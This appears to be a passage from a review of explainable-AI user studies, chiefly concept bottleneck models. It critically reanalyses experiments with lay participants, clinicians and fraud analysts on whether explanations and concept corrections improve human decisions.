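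A developer can also penalise leakage during training, as Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their models sorts news articles with pictures into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, its score for "athletic performance" separated food articles from technology articles, although neither has much to do with athletics. Adding a version of the task leakage measure to the training loss cut leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%. They also replaced the linear label predictor with one that fits a separate curve to each concept. This also reduced leakage, because the encoder had less need to compensate for the predictor's limits. Of the four kinds of concept model they compared on this task, only theirs improved consistently as they corrected more concepts.

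Sorting news into four subjects is easy, however, and their model lost more accuracy on a harder task. In classifying 15 species of bird, its smaller version was 79.3% accurate, compared with 66 to 70% for the other concept models and 91.3% for an unrestricted network of the same size.

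## Experiments with members of the public

Few researchers have checked whether people correct a model's concepts when they have the chance, or whether doing so improves their decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) examined both questions with 705 people recruited online in the UK.

### Emails and sparrows

In the first study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Both models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct, but the five most accurate people in each group won a £5 bonus. The table shows the share of correct answers in each group.

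| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and its concepts, which people could edit | 83% | 83% |

With the emails, all three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy, with no significant differences among them, so most of the gain came from the model's answer. With the sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, while the answer-only group did not. However, neither concept group did significantly better than the answer-only group. Anyone who copied the model's answers would have scored 80%, only about three points below the best groups.

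Concepts should matter most on the two items the model got wrong, where people need a reason to disagree with it. With the emails, people who saw fixed concepts got 68% of these items right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This difference was barely significant, and the group that could edit the concepts showed no significant advantage. With the sparrows, the editing group got 60% right. The overall scores imply about 50% for the fixed-concept group, 55% for the answer-only group and nearly 70% for the unaided group. None of the differences with the sparrows was significant, and they give no sign that concepts kept people from following the model's mistakes.

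Some of the benefit with the sparrows may have come from information about the birds rather than from explanations of the model. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the two concept groups read a list of the six features and which species each one indicated, and that list might have helped just as much without the explanations.

### People who edited and people who did not

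About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow results, the editing group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The difference between this and the answer-only group's 79% was barely statistically significant. Much of their case for interactive models depends on this comparison.

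The comparison is unfair because dropping the non-editors undoes the similarity between groups that random assignment created. People who click on concepts are probably more careful, while the answer-only group keeps its careless members because they had no concepts to click on. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because dropping the non-editors from the email study brought no comparable improvement.

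Their supplement weakens that reply. On the emails, the editing group's odds of a right answer were 1.65 times the unaided group's with everyone included, and 2.04 times with the non-editors excluded. For the sparrows, the figure rose from 1.98 to 2.69. Accuracy rose in both studies, as expected from self-selection, and care may simply help more with unfamiliar birds.

The paper also attributes the sparrow improvement mainly to people resisting the model's errors, because accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on the items the model got wrong and from 89% to 91% on the rest. But the model was right on eight items out of ten, so the gain on those items adds about 1.6 points to the overall score, while the gain on the items it got wrong adds 1.0. The editors were significantly more accurate than the answer-only group only on the items the model got right.

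The sparrow study also excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 of them in the unaided group and nine in the editing group. To refill the groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits non-randomly, though the first 400 alone gave the same results. If the checks removed careless people, the unaided group ended up unusually careful, and the study may understate how much the model helped.

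Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when people find the task hard, the concepts are clear and people actively use them. The concepts were clearer for the sparrows than for the emails. Two of the researchers, marking the concepts independently, agreed on 90% of them for the sparrows and 74% for the emails. But the sparrow task was also less familiar, so the two studies cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of clarity. In the full samples, concepts had a significant advantage over the bare answer only for the emails, where the concepts were vague and people were more confident. A better test of active use would require a randomly chosen group to check every concept.

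### Blackjack

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with advice from a model. From a picture of the cards, the model predicted concepts such as the total value of the player's hand, and suggested a move. Half the players used a model that was right 98.9% of the time. The other half used one that was right 81.3% of the time, because its training pictures had shown a different style of aces and sevens. Within each half, one group saw only the suggestion, another also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts with sliders, and a fourth had sliders and a saliency map.

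The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide, so luck with the cards didn't affect the score. With the better model, accuracy was 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion and 91.0% for those who also saw concepts. With the weaker model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Furby and colleagues report a significant benefit from seeing concepts (p = 0.042), but they used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 13 people in each group, the result is suggestive at best.

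Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 used them. These 23 were not significantly more accurate than the players who left the sliders alone or had none. About two-thirds of the 243 changes, such as moving a slider partway or changing it several times, looked like experiments rather than corrections. Only 29 changes altered the suggested move.

Players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they used the sliders and 77% of the other moves, but slider use was associated with higher accuracy only for the weaker model. Furby and colleagues interpret this as possible over-trust. A player who enters the wrong total for her hand gets advice that suits a different hand, and she may follow it. The accurate model's suggestions did get worse after players changed its concepts. However, players used the sliders on only about 60 moves in the whole experiment, too few to estimate how common such over-trust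 is.

### How many concepts people will read

Six concepts fit easily on a screen, but the usual bottleneck model for birds has 112. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people could handle, with 125 participants recruited online. Each participant in the concept groups looked at photographs of scenes, such as a bedroom, and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. A formula then used those marks to predict which of four scene types a model had chosen.

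| Concepts listed | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct marks would have led to the model's choice. Every error in the last column therefore came from people misjudging the concepts. Another group, which saw example photographs instead of concepts, predicted the model's choice 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds. When asked in a separate question how long an explanation should be, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64.

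Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well people could predict a model's output, not how well they made decisions with its help. But their results on how well people recognized concepts also matter for corrections, since someone who overlooks a concept in a photograph can't tell that the model has missed it.

### Whether other explanations improve decisions

There are far more experiments with other kinds of explanation, but their results are no more encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example. AI advice with an explanation improved people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. The gain over the same kind of advice without an explanation was only 0.09, and in the studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.05 and not significant.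 The type of explanation made no significant difference. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps sometimes helped but often had no effect or did harm.

One reason may be that people barely read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, using information such as grades and debts. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and answered again. Most also saw an explanation of which facts had influenced the AI, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who received it didn't follow it. But they had all already agreed with the AI on that case, so they had little reason to read further.

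Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When it disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Text explanations were persuasive but didn't help people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

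People might learn to use explanations better if they found out how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies, comparing people assisted by an AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Assisted people who got explanations but no feedback on their answers did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. Those who got both tended to do better, by 0.30, though the uncertainty interval included zero. Only ten studies gave feedback and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those ten may explain the difference. Bogani and colleagues deliberately withheld feedback because users often can't check an answer straight away, so their results describe people who have had little chance to learn when the model is reliable.

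### Real corrections and simulated ones

Bogani and colleagues' model identified all 59 test photographs correctly when a computer set all six sparrow concepts to their recorded values. People who could edit the same concepts correctly identified only 60% of the photographs that the model had initially got wrong.

The main reason is that people left most of the errors alone. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts for the sparrows and 22% for the emails, along with 5% and 9% of the right ones. Most concepts are right to begin with, so changing even a small share of them can offset the corrections. For a sparrow with one wrong concept and five right ones, these rates give an average of 0.33 good changes and 0.25 bad ones. For a similar email, they give 0.22 good and 0.45 bad, so most changes would make the concepts less accurate. Some of the bad changes were probably experiments, as in blackjack.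 The recorded email concepts are also doubtful, since language models produced them.

Even an accurate correction to a concept may not lead to a better decision. Furby and colleagues found, in the blackjack experiment and a small companion study with skin specialists, that corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's output. They suspect that people and models give the concepts different weights. The blackjack results only partly support this explanation, because corrections did sometimes improve the weaker model's suggestions. But a player with her own strategy can correct the total of her hand and still reject the move the model then suggests. A simulation misses this because it scores the model's output, whereas in these experiments the person makes the final decision.

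Experts may behave differently. A radiologist already knows what a bone spur looks like, so a list of concepts would teach her less than it taught the sparrow volunteers. But she should be better at spotting a wrong score. Furby and colleagues think blackjack players followed the model when they were unsure, while the skin specialists treated it as a second opinion.

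## Experiments and deployments with clinicians

Good experiments with clinicians are scarce. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations of AI systems for medical images. Of these, 37 used attributions such as heatmaps, 11 used examples such as similar earlier cases, and six used concepts. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk.

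### Rated usefulness and measured decisions

Ud Din and colleagues also counted how the results came out in the studies that measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
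| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues call the first row "actionability", but the studies behind it mostly asked clinicians to rate how useful an explanation was. Orgad and colleagues propose a much stricter test, which requires a changed decision. A doctor can find a heatmap clear and helpful and then follow a wrong diagnosis more readily because of it. In one of the eight low-risk studies, 27 ophthalmologists who looked at six kinds of explanation often understood less than they thought.

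The figure of 23 out of 34 for decisions also overstates the benefit of explanations. Some of those studies compared explained AI with no AI at all, so the benefit may have come from the AI's prediction. Ud Din and colleagues cite as a positive result a study in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. But the prediction accounted for 5.2 of those 6 percentage points, and the heatmaps made no significant difference.

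The reviewers conclude that examples and concepts look more promising than heatmaps, but there is little evidence for this. Their main support for examples is an experiment by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), the largest in the review, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. The two positive safety results come from studies with the same first author, one with 16 readers and the other with 10. For concepts, the largest study measured how useful clinicians found the explanations, not whether their diagnoses improved.

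Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) found that concept scores and prototypes made six doctors more confident in a model's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result as evidence against attributions, although it is evidence against concepts and prototypes.

### Heatmaps

Besides comparing explained predictions with unexplained ones, researchers have to include some wrong predictions. If the AI is always right, anything that persuades doctors to follow it will improve their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation.

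In an experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The heatmap brought no significant gain, even though it always came last, when the surgeons had already spent more time with each scan. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the decisions the surgeons changed because of a heatmap were changes for the worse, but do not give separate accuracy figures for cases where the AI's prediction was wrong.

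Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer diagnoses, starting with a confidence score and adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone, and found the detailed explanations harder to understand. The explanations tended to help when the AI was right and do harm when it was wrong.

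Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested the effect of wrong predictions more directly. They asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces, chosen so that the AI was wrong on one in three. The geneticists answered first on their own and again after seeing the AI's prediction. 13 of them, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to the prediction. The table shows the change in the geneticists' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

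| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| AI wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |

Wrong predictions misled geneticists with and without heatmaps about equally. Sümer and colleagues say the explanations prompted users to evaluate wrong predictions critically. The geneticists with heatmaps did lose more confidence in those cases (0.15 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.06 for those without), but this didn't lead them to the right diagnosis. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, though the averages don't suggest one.

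This study also casts doubt on the tally of rated usefulness. Ud Din and colleagues count it as positive and report high satisfaction with the explanations, but Sümer and colleagues report that users liked the AI's predictions and were sceptical of the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues used an AI model to help extract data from the papers and acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretations, so other entries in the tally may contain similar mistakes.

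Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, that physicians paid no more attention to an AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Closer attention to the explanations might have helped them catch more errors. The study took place in a mock intensive care unit, where each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis by examining a mannequin and the patient's data, while an experimenter played the nurse. The physicians had to prescribe fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, and some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe.

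An experiment with 92 radiologists by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had a similar result. Across 2,760 decisions about mammograms, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their 51 studies because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand instead of generating them from a model. This hardly matters for testing how doctors react. If a hand-made heatmap doesn't alert a radiologist to an error, there is little reason to expect that a computed one will, especially since it may also misdescribe the model.

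Heatmaps did help radiologists identify lung lesions in an experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, so they evidently help with some tasks, but nobody can yet predict which ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review that covers more than imaging, describes an experiment in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting the AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect ones. However, the review also lists this experiment among three in which clinicians relied on the AI too much or showed a related bias, especially when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

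### Concepts

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to name the features dermatologists look for when they suspect melanoma, such as an irregular pattern of pigment, and to mark where they appear on the skin. The study had 116 clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. They were more confident and trusted the AI more when it explained its diagnoses than when it gave the diagnosis alone, but they were not significantly more accurate.

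A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 close-up photographs, half showing melanomas and half ordinary moles, first with the AI's diagnosis and later with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

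Each photograph counts for 6.25 points of balanced accuracy in this test, so the average gain is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The dermatologists also always saw the explanations second, on photographs they had already diagnosed with the AI's help. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but practice with the system could have helped even those who had forgotten every image. A control group that saw only the AI's diagnosis both times would have shown whether repetition contributed to the gain.

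The paper gives little evidence that explanations helped dermatologists notice the AI's wrong diagnoses. Eye tracking showed that they looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, both with explanations (22.7 against 16.7) and without (19.6 against 14.2). When the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two phases. The dermatologists also agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second phase, in 658 of the 753 cases in the eye-tracking analysis, up from 644. Part of the gain may therefore have come from following a fairly accurate model more often.

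Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the second study found a gain and the first did not. The newer model had a higher balanced accuracy (86.5% against 81%). The dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The software also showed only the explanation it was most confident in, whereas the earlier version showed all of them, including doubtful ones. If that last change explains the gain, it fits Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that people recognise concepts less reliably as the list of concepts grows.

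The newer model predicts the diagnosis and the features in separate output layers that use the same intermediate numbers, so it is not a concept bottleneck. The researchers chose this design so that the model could also learn from images without labelled features. The diagnosis doesn't depend on the features the model names, so a dermatologist could not change it by correcting a feature. The study is evidence that explanations in dermatologists' vocabulary may help them, but it doesn't show whether correcting a model is useful.

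Furby and colleagues let clinicians correct a model's concepts in a small companion to their blackjack experiment. Twelve doctors with expertise in skin disease each looked at ten photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on seven of the ten photographs. The doctors were right 78.3% of the time. All of them could see and edit the concepts, so the study can't show how they would have done with only the model's diagnosis, or without the model.

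Seven of the twelve doctors made 93 concept edits in total, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Doctors who made edits were about as accurate as those who didn't (78.6% against 78.0%). Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66% of the time on photographs where they made edits, and 82% of the time on the others. Because 66% is close to the model's true accuracy of 70%, Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. A simpler explanation is that doctors edited the concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis.

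Newer methods find concepts in a model that has already been trained, and so far their developers have tested them mainly by asking clinicians for ratings. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extracts concepts from models that predict, for example, whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. Each concept combines several measurements over a stretch of time, such as a run of abnormal kidney results. Four clinicians gave the concepts average plausibility ratings between 4.07 and 4.40, on the kind of scale that usually runs from 1 to 5. These ratings are a reasonable first check on whether the concepts make medical sense, but they don't show that a doctor would make better decisions with them.

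### Prototypes and the differences between clinicians

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype network in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head. They did this three times, at least a day apart: alone, with the model's estimate, and with both its estimate and its explanation. The explanation showed regions of the new scan beside similar regions of earlier scans for which the gestational age was known.

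| | Average error in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 |
| Model alone | 9.4 |

The model's estimate made a significant difference, but the explanation did not (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups, although the same ten clinicians took part each time. A paired test on the individual changes they published gives a p-value of about 0.35, so the explanation's effect is still not significant. The clinicians would have done even better by copying the model's estimate.

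The effect of explanations varied widely among clinicians. Error fell for six clinicians, by 7.1 days for two of them, and rose for four, by more than four days for two of them. One of the two whose error grew most wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The other found it interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion. Age, experience and opinions about AI before the study did not predict who would benefit.

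Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). Their ratings were therefore informative in this study, unlike those in the earlier prescribing research that Nicolson and colleagues cite. But ten people are too few to be sure of this. The ratings were also collected only after the test, so a hospital could not use them to decide in advance which staff should get explanations.

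The model's estimates were sometimes further from the truth than the clinician's own, which let the researchers study over-reliance without planting errors. They counted a response as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own, or didn't when it was worse. By this measure, 65.8% of responses were appropriate without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. Clinicians' confidence in their answers rose slightly with explanations, but their trust in the model didn't. By the end of the study, clinicians were less comfortable with using such a tool at work than at the start.

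The task may not have been a fair test of the explanations, because sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the head and comparing the result with a growth chart, not by judging how old a fetus looks. Several complained that the highlighted regions made no sense to them. Nicolson and colleagues suggest training clinicians to read the explanations, or designing explanations that follow clinicians' own reasoning. A concept model could do the latter by reporting head measurements.

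### Concepts compared with heatmaps

A hospital choosing between concept-based explanations and heatmaps would learn most from an experiment that gave both to similar clinicians, for the same model and patients, and compared their diagnoses. No study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues quite does this. They call such direct comparisons rare and name three studies of prostate MRI as an exception.

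In two of the prostate studies, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2022, 2024) gave ten radiologists attribution maps. They found no more lesions with the maps than without them, and rated the maps as hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In the third, Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists an interactive system that explained its findings through concepts. The radiologists understood and trusted the system, and scored lesions more accurately with it. Ud Din and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one.

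But the studies also differed in their readers and their design. The concept system was interactive, which could have helped regardless of what the explanations contained. It also wasn't a pure concept system, since the reviewers' table of methods lists it under both Grad-CAM and a concept method. Because of these differences, the contrast can't replace a direct comparison, though it is a good reason to run one.

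Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of explanation, and the gastroenterologists who took part preferred the concepts. However, there were only five of them, and their preference does not show that concepts improved their diagnoses. In the skin study by Furby and colleagues, the six doctors who had both saliency maps and concepts were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the six who had only concepts. The difference was not significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.09). If the difference is real, the two kinds of explanation may work better together, and a hospital could easily provide both.

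### Written reasoning

Language models can explain their diagnoses to doctors in sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on such explanations among the studies here, with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases, which combined a short description of the patient with CT or MRI images, and typed in an answer instead of picking from a list. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups, one of which worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

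The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with only a diagnosis (p = 0.040). The list of five diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

Their figures support a different account. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right in each format, and how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

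| Format | Model right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses (first on the list) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists shown the model's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown only a diagnosis, and less often than those shown the list. They still did better than those shown only a diagnosis, because they followed right diagnoses somewhat more often and because the model gave more right diagnoses. Asking a language model to reason before it answers can improve the answer, so a hospital could get more right diagnoses from the model without showing doctors the reasoning.

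Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. When they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had a significant advantage. When they looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers note that this analysis excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. The advantage over a bare diagnosis also lost significance when they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills (p = 0.081).

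The results for wrong advice also rest on very few cases. A model with 80% accuracy is wrong on four of 20 cases, and the bare-diagnosis format was wrong on five. Errors that were easier or harder for a radiologist to spot could have changed the comparison. Still, the list's poor result deserves attention because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others.

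None of this tests whether the written reasons are faithful, and work by Bolla and colleagues gives some grounds to doubt that they are. Unfaithful reasons, like unfaithful heatmaps, may still help a radiologist who can check them against the scan.

### Explanations in working hospitals

Doctors in a reader study only have to look at the images. Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies that tested AI with explanations in the clinic on real or nearly real patients, and the results differed considerably.

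Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) deployed an AI system in an emergency department to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It showed 45 physicians its prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap. The model was highly accurate, but according to a review by Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The review describes no group that saw predictions without heatmaps and gives no separate results for wrong predictions, so the study can't isolate the effect of the heatmap. Emergency physicians can also examine the patient and consider symptoms and laboratory tests, so another reading of the X-ray may have added little to what they knew.

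Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had more success in diagnosing narrowing of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. Their system graded the narrowing from ultrasound video and highlighted the relevant areas in real time, and diagnosis improved significantly across three medical centres. Ud Din and colleagues see the contrast with the emergency department as a sign of how much the clinical setting and the design of the explanation matter. But their account doesn't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the grade, and the neurosurgeons' results show how easily the benefit of a prediction can be mistaken for the benefit of an explanation.

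The largest deployment of a concept model was in obstetrics. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed a concept bottleneck model for the ultrasound scans used to monitor a baby's growth, and tried it with 46 clinicians across six hospitals. The model explains its assessment of a scan through anatomical landmarks and image quality, which sonographers already check. The clinicians found these explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases.

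That is a good result for a concept model outside the laboratory, and it is less likely to depend on one department's habits because it comes from six hospitals. But it is again a rating, and Ud Din and colleagues do not list the study among those that measured diagnostic decisions, trust or safety. They also mention no comparison with the same model's output without explanations. It is unclear whether the clinicians needed the landmarks to know what to fix or would have taken equally good scans if told only that the image was inadequate. The hospitals could find out by switching off the explanations for a random half of the scans and comparing the resulting images and measurements.

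None of the 51 studies measured whether patients fared better, and none followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust a model or stopped reading its explanations.

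## Studies of fraud analysts and lenders

Fraud review is a good place to test whether explanations improve professionals' decisions. An online shop learns that it approved a fraudulent purchase when the real cardholder disputes the charge, and it can calculate what the mistake cost, whereas a hospital may never learn whether an explanation helped a patient. Researchers have run two such experiments in fraud review, both with the same three analysts.

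### Two experiments on fraud review

A large online retailer scored each purchase for fraud with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Software approved purchases with low scores, rejected those with high scores, and left the uncertain ones to the analysts.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 of these uncertain purchases, chosen so that half were fraudulent. At first the analysts saw only the details of each purchase, such as the shipping address and time since the last transaction. Next they also saw the fraud score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

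In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate doubtful purchases to a senior colleague. They also added two sham explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions.

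The new experiment also measured the cost of mistakes in dollars. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a loss of $300, because it also brings fees, possible penalties and more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 order costs only $80, since the customer may pay another way and will probably return. The researchers divided the total loss by what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions.

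| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Also SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Also LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
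| Also random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Also irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, though the gain over the score alone was not significant. In the second, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without reducing the revenue lost, and the sham explanations did about as well as the real ones.

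In 2022, the analysts' accuracy was below 85% under every condition. They would have scored 85% by approving every purchase, since 15% were fraudulent. The reported times include ten minutes for every escalated purchase. The score cut escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved, so the analysts themselves worked only slightly faster.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the changes in design. The fraud rate cannot be the whole reason, because the score would still have looked harmful if the analysts had made errors at the 2021 rates on purchases with 15% fraud. Their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details only, 72% with the score and 78 to 81% with explanations. The 2021 result came from only 200 purchases, so chance may have contributed. Analysts who expected little fraud may also have judged an artificially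 balanced sample badly.

The two experiments' findings on explanations conflict less than the later paper suggests. That paper describes the earlier experiment's gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

Both experiments presented the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results. In 2022 the analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the sham ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. One analyst said in an interview that they stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another checked each one carefully. Real explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but they didn't escalate fewer purchases.

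Three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general, although they were all the staff the retailer had available. The experiments also used a random forest and lists of features, so they leave open whether concepts would have helped.

### Concepts for fraud analysts

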